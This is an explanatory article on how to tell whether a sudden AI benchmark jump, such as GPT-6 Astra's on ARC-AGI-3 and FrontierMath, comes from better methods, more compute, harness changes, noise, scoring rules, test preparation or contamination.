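# Better method or more compute: finding the cause of a sudden AI benchmark jump

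## What can make a benchmark score jump?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. Scores usually climb along a rough trend from one model to the next, and a jump is a rise to well above the trend for that date. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0%. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the two models almost level on the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, at 61.2 and 60.9. Within a week, however, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company that produces the index, reported a 6-point gain on a revised version.

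Astra improved more on some tasks than on others. A new training method could cause uneven gains, and so could more compute or a change in the testing procedure. The developer has most of the information needed to determine the cause.

### How developers make and test a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development process into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other material. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens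 or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not yet been trained to be useful.

In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples of good work. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good answers and penalizes its bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in pretraining and post-training.

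Answering questions also takes computation, called inference compute. It grows when the model reasons at greater length, makes more attempts or uses tools such as a web browser more often. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, leading developers have sold "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

To test a model, an evaluator writes a prompt around each task, chooses settings and limits, and runs the model inside a harness, the software that gives it memory and tools. The evaluator then grades the output by matching it against an answer key, running test programs on it, or having a second model judge it. Any of these choices can change the score.

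### Seven candidate causes

1. A better training method. A new network design, or a new rule for turning rewards into changes of weight, gets more out of each operation. The Transformer, the design beneath most current language models, is the standard example.
2. Better data. The learning procedure stays the same, but the developer filters the text more carefully, mixes it differently, adds machine-written examples or builds better practice environments for reinforcement learning.
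3. A larger training run. The developer follows the old recipe with more chips or more time, usually on a bigger network and more data.
4. More inference compute. The weights do not change at all. On another version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model 43 points at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, with an average task taking about 3 minutes in one case and 19 in the other.
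5. Distillation. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger one, and so gets much of the teacher's ability cheaply.
6. A changed harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that a switch of harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.
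7. Preparation for the test. A developer can train on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, or the questions and answers can find their way into the training data, which is contamination. Testers guard against this with unpublished questions: Artificial Analysis now gives evaluations with private questions or answers 45% of the weight in its index.

Several of these usually change at once. OpenAI credits Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as people intend), but does not say how much each contributed to any score.

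### Effective compute

Researchers can express the effects of better methods and larger runs in one unit, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since some reference date. Suppose a developer's new run uses 4 times as many operations as its old one, and its new method needs only half as many operations as the old method to reach any given level of capability. The new model should then be as capable as one trained by the old method with 8 times as many operations as the old run. Effective compute has doubled three times, twice because of more computing and once because of the better method.

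In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in image recognition in 2012, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, and the caution is justified because the estimate applies an efficiency gain measured at one modest level of performance on one image task to the largest runs in every field.

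They also specify that the product compares the new method with a hypothetical one in which engineers take the old models and "scale up" with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Nobody runs that alternative at full size, because it would cost a lot of money and produce an obsolete model. The comparison is even harder for a jump. If no earlier model reached the new score, researchers have to extrapolate how far the old method would need to be scaled up to reach it.

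The algebra shows why a score cannot separate the two factors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Write *A* for that efficiency, relative to the reference date, and *T* for training compute. Effective compute is then

*E* = *A* × *T*, or in logarithms, log *E* = log *A* + log *T*.

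At best, a benchmark score depends only on *E*. If the score implies that *E* has risen 8-fold, *T* may have risen 4-fold and *A* 2-fold, *T* may have risen 8-fold with no new method, or *A* may have risen 8-fold on the same computing budget. A more precise score would not distinguish these cases, because there is one equation with two unknowns.

Working out even *E* from a score requires knowing the curve that connects compute with performance on that test. Percentage scores flatten out near 100, so the step from 83.0% to 97.6% does not correspond to any obvious multiple of compute. A developer knows its own *T* and can trace the curve by training smaller models with the old method. Outsiders have to estimate both *T* and the curve. They must also allow for inference compute, the harness and preparation for the test, which can raise the score without changing *A* or *T*.

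### Where the categories blur

Some of the confusion arises because the word "algorithm" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means the learning procedure, which consists of the network's design and the rules by which the network changes during training. In the broad sense, an algorithmic gain is anything that gives a higher score from the same training compute, including better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page uses the broad sense, counting algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. This is the natural choice for anyone who measures progress by compute saved, because a given saving counts the same whichever of them produced it.

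A large "algorithmic" gain may come mostly from better training data rather than a clever new equation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year overall, which would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. He suspects that most of it came from data, as developers moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they care about. He is not fully convinced, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

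Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the technique behind o1, combined a new method, a new use for training compute, and a reason to generate longer answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models. Based on that curve, it estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions, although the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the compute. Developers quickly began to use more compute for reasoning training, which also made long answers useful enough to justify the extra compute.

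The same analysis made a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer answers. It compared the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without "extended thinking" on the same weights. About half the gain came from the reasoning training and half from the additional thinking, which made the output 10 to 20 times longer. This estimate assumes that the newer model is essentially the older one plus reasoning training, which outsiders cannot confirm. The two effects are also less independent than the even split suggests, because the model can use a long chain of reasoning well only if training has taught it how.

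The efficiency gain from distillation depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Ho cites DistilBERT, a student model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. If an analyst counts only the student's training, as is usual, efficiency has risen more than 30-fold. If the analyst also counts the teacher's, the total is 103% of BERT's training compute, so there is no saving. Both calculations are correct, but only the second includes all the compute needed to reach that capability for the first time.

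Last, the two factors in the product may not be independent. A scale-dependent method is one whose efficiency gain changes, usually growing, as training compute increases. Suppose a method is worth a factor of 2 on a small run and a factor of 3 on a run 4 times as large. Moving from the small run to the large one raises effective compute from 2 units to 12, a 6-fold increase, though compute rose only 4-fold and the method stayed the same. An analyst who divides 6 by 4 will report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much measured progress may come from applying steadily growing compute budgets to a few older ideas. Its experiments were small, and its conclusion about frontier models is an extrapolation. Still, because a method's gain can depend on scale, even a developer with complete records sometimes can't separate the effect of a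 better method from that of more compute.

### Why forecasters want to know the cause

Two models can make the same jump for different reasons and lead to quite different expectations for the following year.

A much larger training run can make a score jump. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fourfold a year, so a developer that suddenly trains with 16 times its previous compute gets two years of that growth at once. Its score jumps, then rises slowly until the old trend catches up, unless the developer starts getting money and chips faster than before.

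Compute for reinforcement learning could temporarily grow much faster than total training compute because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to total training compute, and increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than 5. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that compute for reasoning training, then growing tenfold every few months, would slow to the general rate of fourfold a year once it reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Progress might then slow too.

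Rivals can copy a better method or find it themselves, so a jump caused by one implies that other developers will soon make it too. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1 within months and with less training compute. Ho finds this unsurprising if methods and data improve several-fold a year, and even less surprising if DeepSeek also distilled from a stronger model. A scale-dependent method would spread less evenly, because rivals with small budgets would gain less from it. Distillation moves weaker models closer to the stronger model they learn from, but it cannot directly improve the best models, which have no better model to learn from.

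Cost limits the gains from inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's published results that a gain available from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concluded that most further progress along this path would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer. This conclusion holds for a fixed method, but a better method can offset some of the cost. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task.

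The cause of a jump also bears on whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues propose, more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce more capable AI. They ask whether this loop could speed up with training compute held fixed. A jump that came from better methods using the same training compute would be evidence that it might. If the jump came from a larger run, or from a method that helps only in larger runs, the loop would still depend on getting more chips.

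A jump caused by a changed harness or by preparation for the test is the weakest basis for a forecast. A better harness can often raise older models' scores too, so the gap between generations shrinks once someone tests them all in the same way. Practice on one benchmark gives little reason to expect a similar rise on the next. These are also the causes outsiders have the best chance of checking, because they can run a new test, or rerun an old one under common settings, without the developer's training records.

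## Is the jump partly a product of how the test was run or prepared for?

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, give an unusually clear measurement of how much a harness can change a score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, released the benchmark in March 2026. Within about six months the best published score rose from below 1% to 99.9%. Some of that rise came from better models, and some from a change in what the testing software let a model retain.

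### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based environments that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid, tries actions, and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers left out language and factual knowledge, so a model gains little from what it has read. The benchmark has 135 handmade environments, and anyone can play the 25 in the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

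A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human player. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), this rule took effect on April 14, replacing a baseline set by the second-best human. The old baseline was harder to match, so scores from the launch are not strictly comparable with later ones.

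On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out why the scores were so low. The models often noticed what a single action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and after beating one level they failed to use what it should have taught them on the next. ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which was still very low for a system that had recently solved open problems in mathematics.

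OpenAI's engineers suspected the harness, the official software used to run the test. Their *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, describes two features of it that would hamper any player. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost its record of the moves too.

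The engineers reran the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. "Compaction" replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither training nor longer answers can explain the gain, because the weights were the same in both runs and the model wrote less. OpenAI reported the final score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

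On the same questions, the settings raised Sol's score a little under threefold. Sol's 38.3% is about five times its official 7.8%, but the two scores come from different questions, the first from the public set and the second from the semi-private one. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* rests on a similar mismatch. It compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for Anthropic's model, a result from the official leaderboard, which uses semi-private questions and the official harness.

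The two sets differ in difficulty, though which is harder isn't obvious. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder, so a model should do better on the semi-private ones. Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The policy allows for a gap of up to 15 points between the sets, and with only 25 public games, luck on a few levels or some earlier exposure to the games could produce Sol's 5.5-point gap.

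In his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every paying user can switch on. He grants that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. His rule is sensible for judging whether a score is honest, but a score that meets it may still not be comparable with last year's, because a legitimate setting can inflate a jump if the older model ran without it.

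In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a claimed score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the semi-private set. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which treats all providers alike and leaves the model to keep its own notes. It scored 99.9% in the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The adapter run cost about $19,000, and the standard run cost about $26,000.

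| Model | Harness | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | standard | semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | standard | semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

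With the adapter, Astra's score also barely depended on its reasoning effort setting. The score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings in the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter, even with effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for more of the gain than retained reasoning does. This is a guess, because ARC Prize's table has no runs with only one of the two features.

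Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage, notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. This reduces the gap from 92 points to 55, which is still very large.

Dividing the 92 points between model and harness requires Sol's semi-private score with the adapter. If the settings added 25 points, as they did on the public games, Sol would have reached about 33%. If they multiplied the score by the same factor as on the public games, it would have reached about 22%. Hacker News commenter intenex quoted a note from the launch scorecard that put the score at around 30%, which is consistent with these estimates. If it was 30%, switching the harness first and then the model attributes 22 points to the harness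 and 70 to the model. Switching the model first attributes 37 points to the harness and 55 to the model. The split depends on the order because the adapter raised the stronger model's score by more. Either way, the model accounts for more than half of the jump.

All this assumes that the standard harness was the same in July and September, which the published descriptions do not settle. In July, OpenAI described a record of moves with brief notes, all of which could be truncated. In September, ARC Prize described notes that the model chooses to keep "throughout the environment". These may describe the same software, but notes that last for a whole game would survive truncation. If ARC Prize added that feature over the summer, Astra had a better memory than Sol even in the "standard" runs. The changelog covers scoring rules and game versions but not harness versions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3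 Benchmarking Harness* calls the software a beta, which usually means it is still changing. The code is open, so an outsider can check its revision history. Rerunning Sol in the September version would show how much any change affected its score.

Spending limits need the same check. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but the listed costs for Astra range from roughly $17,000 to $50,000. If ARC Prize held earlier models to the cap and lifted it for Astra, the earlier models had less opportunity to explore.

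Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of a software kit for AI agents, reports a run outside the official rules in which Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games. The model had scored 30.2% officially. The harness let it search a log of the whole game and write and run programs, and it produced 734 scripts. A model already on sale in July could therefore come as close to 100% as Astra did, apparently on the public games. But the harness may be less general than the company suggests. Its code borrows from PRO-LONG, an earlier harness whose makers had worked with ARC Prize on testing the benchmark, so it probably falls on the wrong side of Chollet's line.

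Some evidence supports Chollet's position. The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, running in a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. In that case, much of the intelligence was in the harness and came from the people who wrote it.

The basic check on any claimed jump is to run the old and new models in the same harness, and preferably in two. An outsider can do this if both models are still on sale. But companies withdraw old models, and the runs can be expensive, so the comparison often relies on whatever settings the tester used the first time.

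### Chance

A model rarely gets exactly the same score twice. Language models choose each token partly at random, and on a short test a few lucky choices show up in the total. Many reasoning papers use AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. For a test of *n* questions and a probability *p* of success, the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

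√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. About one run in twenty would miss the true value by more than 18 points. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified the same formula gives about 2 points.

The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference on 30 questions is about 13 points. An evaluator can make a more precise comparison by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. Say the new model solves 8 questions that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one solved, a rise of 20 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses produce a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so even a 20-point gain on 30 questions could be luck.

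Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much of this variation occurs in practice. They reran small open models on mathematics competitions, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. On the smallest benchmarks, the standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points. Scores also changed with other settings that papers often leave out, including the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses tokens), the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and the hardware and software that ran the model.

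They then retested published methods under common settings. Many of the gains that papers had credited to reinforcement learning shrank to a few points or could not be told apart from noise, and some did not carry over to a newer competition. Gains from training on worked examples held up better. The models were small, mostly with a few billion weights, and scores will vary less for a frontier model that solves nearly everything on a test. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about new training methods, because the evidence for them is often a gain of a few points on a few dozen questions.

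Reporting the best of several runs also biases a score upward. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the best of five will on average be almost 6 points above the model's true level. This can happen without dishonesty, since people tend to look for mistakes after a low score and accept a high one. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the GPT-6 launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. The post's FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch, and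 proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

ARC Prize does not average over runs either. In its standard-harness tests, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none" and only 17.5% at "low", which is one sign of instability or of something odd in the settings. A swing of that size could reverse a close contest but could not turn 7.8% into 62.7%, particularly as Astra also scored above 50% at each of the three highest effort settings.

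### Scoring rules that make steady progress look sudden

Some jumps are real increases in the test score but come from steady improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about 3% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 100% it solves them all. Accuracy per step rises by ten points each time, but the last increase produces most of the gain in the score.

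In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that the scoring rule could make gradual improvement look sudden. Researchers had reported that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew, with scores near zero for small models and a sharp rise beyond a certain size. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the rise became gradual. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' scores were low but above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported cases of sudden emergence came from two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

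Jason Wei, who had led an earlier paper on emergent abilities, replied that for many tasks people want the exact answer, and that a sum with most of its digits right is still wrong. A smooth measure chosen afterwards may also do little to help predict when the useful ability will arrive. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then found tasks on which performance stayed at the level of guessing until the model's pretraining error fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. So scoring rules explain many of the early examples, but probably not all.

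Whether a strict scoring rule turned steady progress into a leap affects what to expect next. If it did, there may have been no new method and no unusually large training run, and older models were closer to success than you would guess from their scores. Researchers can check this with a finer measure, such as partial credit, the number of steps completed or the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Outsiders can do this when the tester publishes full transcripts, though they seldom get the probabilities for closed models.

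ARC-AGI-3 has a steep scoring rule of this kind. At its launch the benchmark squared a model's efficiency on each level, as The Decoder explained, so a model that needed twice as many actions as the human standard got a quarter of the credit. If four successive models each completed every level with half as many actions as the one before, starting at eight times the human number, their scores would be about 2%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The last model would look like a breakthrough, although the improvement from each model to the next was by the same factor.

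Squaring efficiency in the score may account for less of Astra's jump than the arithmetic suggests. Frontier models that have understood a game usually play it about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected that they might need far more actions. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. If models mostly either understand a game or don't, the higher score reflects more games understood, and squaring the efficiency does not exaggerate the rise much. Replays of the public games are available, so anyone can count the levels Sol and Astra completed and check whether that count also jumps.

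### Training for the test

A developer who knows what a benchmark looks like can prepare for it without seeing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. Their paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measures how much it distorts comparisons between models. They do not regard it as cheating. If a benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, a developer may reasonably add some to the training data. But the model will then score higher than an equally capable model that hasn't had that practice.

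They took 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. For each benchmark they fitted an equation of the form

accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + error.

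Here *C* is pretraining compute, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than random guessing. Beyond *c*, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

At first the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, which an analyst could easily have taken for an algorithmic gain. The three researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, giving each a short period of extra training on the same set of practice questions for each task. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. When the researchers refitted the equation, *θ* was close to zero and no longer statistically significant.

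That result alone does not prove that the newer models had been trained for the task, since fine-tuning may have hidden an advantage they had for some other reason. Two further experiments make this less likely. In the first, the researchers used only older models, fine-tuned half of them on the task, and reproduced the kind of gap they had seen between old and new models. In the second, they rewrote HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the newer models had shown no advantage, in the multiple-choice format of MMLU, and the newer models pulled ahead. Both versions tested the same common sense, so the advantage must have depended a lot on the format.

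Fine-tuning the models also changed how some abilities seemed to emerge. Before fine-tuning, only large models scored above chance on MMLU. Afterward, much smaller models did too, and accuracy grew more smoothly with compute. The apparent threshold in ability was therefore partly the size at which models could handle the question format without fine-tuning.

The study does not show that models stopped improving after 2023. It covers only two older benchmarks and base models of up to 70 billion weights, and because it controls for compute, it does not measure progress that came from larger runs. Two models that perform equally on school arithmetic after the same practice may differ greatly at programming. The tester must also be able to train the model's weights further, which rules out most leading models. A developer could apply the method to its own old and new models at modest cost, and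 this would be one of the more informative experiments to publish after a jump.

Keeping questions secret doesn't protect against this kind of preparation. A company that wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3 could have its staff, or another model, write thousands of small games with hidden rules and use them for reinforcement learning. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion that intenex started quoted a February 2026 post in which Chollet predicted that scores would rise fast if large laboratories began "directly targeting the benchmark". Only OpenAI can establish whether it trained Astra on such games. Outsiders can look for signs of this by testing Astra on interactive tasks that also require exploration but otherwise resemble the benchmark as little as possible. If practice explains the jump, Astra's advantage over Sol should be much smaller on those tasks.

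### Contamination and private questions

Contamination is a narrower problem in which the training data contains the test's actual questions or answers. Benchmarks spread across the web in papers, code repositories and discussions, and developers collect much of the web for training. The simplest check is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, because others can't access the data, and the search misses questions that have been reworded. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased and translated test questions. The model matched GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on several benchmarks, and a search for matching strings did not detect the altered questions.

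Outsiders can instead write new questions and see whether scores fall. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some model families scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions word for word also tended to drop more, as one would expect if memory had helped them. If the new questions are slightly harder, a model that never saw the originals will look contaminated, so Zhang and his colleagues had people solve both sets to compare their difficulty.

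Testers can also withhold questions from the start. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, reports top scores only on non-public question sets. The protection is weaker for commercial models, because the questions must pass through the provider's computers. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to keep no data, switches off web search during tests, and replaces the benchmark with a new version about once a year. It still acknowledges that some questions may leak over time.

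ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Anyone can train on the public questions, and a model that has should do unusually well on them. If the semi-private questions later leak too, the gap should close. This check is useful but coarse. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closely matched, ARC Prize treats a difference of more than 3 points as suspicious when it verifies an entry. On ARC-AGI-3, where the sets differ in difficulty, it allows 15 points, so a leak that adds 10 could go unnoticed. The gap also closes as a model approaches 100% on both sets, even without a leak, so the check works least well for the highest-scoring models.

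Adding private questions can change a ranking for reasons unrelated to leaks. Artificial Analysis increased the private share of its Intelligence Index just after the launch of GPT-6, but TNW notes that the same revision also added harder tasks. A model that falls several places after such a change may have ranked higher before because the questions were familiar. It may also be weaker at the skills the new tasks require, work poorly with their harness, or have been only a point or two from its neighbors, which is well within the noise. To isolate the effect of secrecy, the tester would have to give each model a public and a private version of the same test, with the same mix of skills and the same difficulty.

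Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to examine. Outsiders cannot check a private set for wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, or repeat the test themselves. They have to trust the organization that holds the questions, including its account of who paid for them and who has seen them.

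## Does the jump appear across many benchmarks, and does it break the earlier trend?

A jump may appear on only one test, even if it persists when someone reruns both models under the same settings. Before looking for its cause, an analyst needs to know whether the new model also improved on other tests, and whether the improvement exceeds what the earlier trend predicted. Both comparisons require a common scale, because a ten-point increase on an easy test can reflect a very different gain in ability from the same increase on a hard one.

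### One scale for many benchmarks

Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did, since students often take different exams of different difficulty. Item response theory, the statistical method they use, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their formula underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability:

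score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A benchmark's slope affects how sudden the same gain in capability looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

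The fit estimates every *C*, *D* and *α* together from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

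The formula treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues admit this is not true but kept the assumption for simplicity, then looked at where the predictions failed. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimize for different things. The same check is useful after a jump. The gain is general if most of the new model's scores rise about as much as its ECI predicts, and specialized if a few rise far more than the rest.

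### Why the strongest models get wide error bars

A model that scores near 100% on a test could be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can measure. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates this uncertainty using a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

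The uncertainty about capability widens because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%. At a score of *p*, one extra point of capability raises the expected score by *α* × *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25*α* at 50% and 0.0475*α* at 95%, about a fifth as much. If the noise in the score stays the same, the uncertainty about capability is about five times as large at 95% as at 50%.

The effect is visible at the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the 90% interval was 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 and 6.4 points wide for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of the difference arises because two older models fix the scale, and Fable 5 is well above both. Adding harder benchmarks helps less at first, because most scores on a new test are on the flat bottom of the curve until more models do well on it. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

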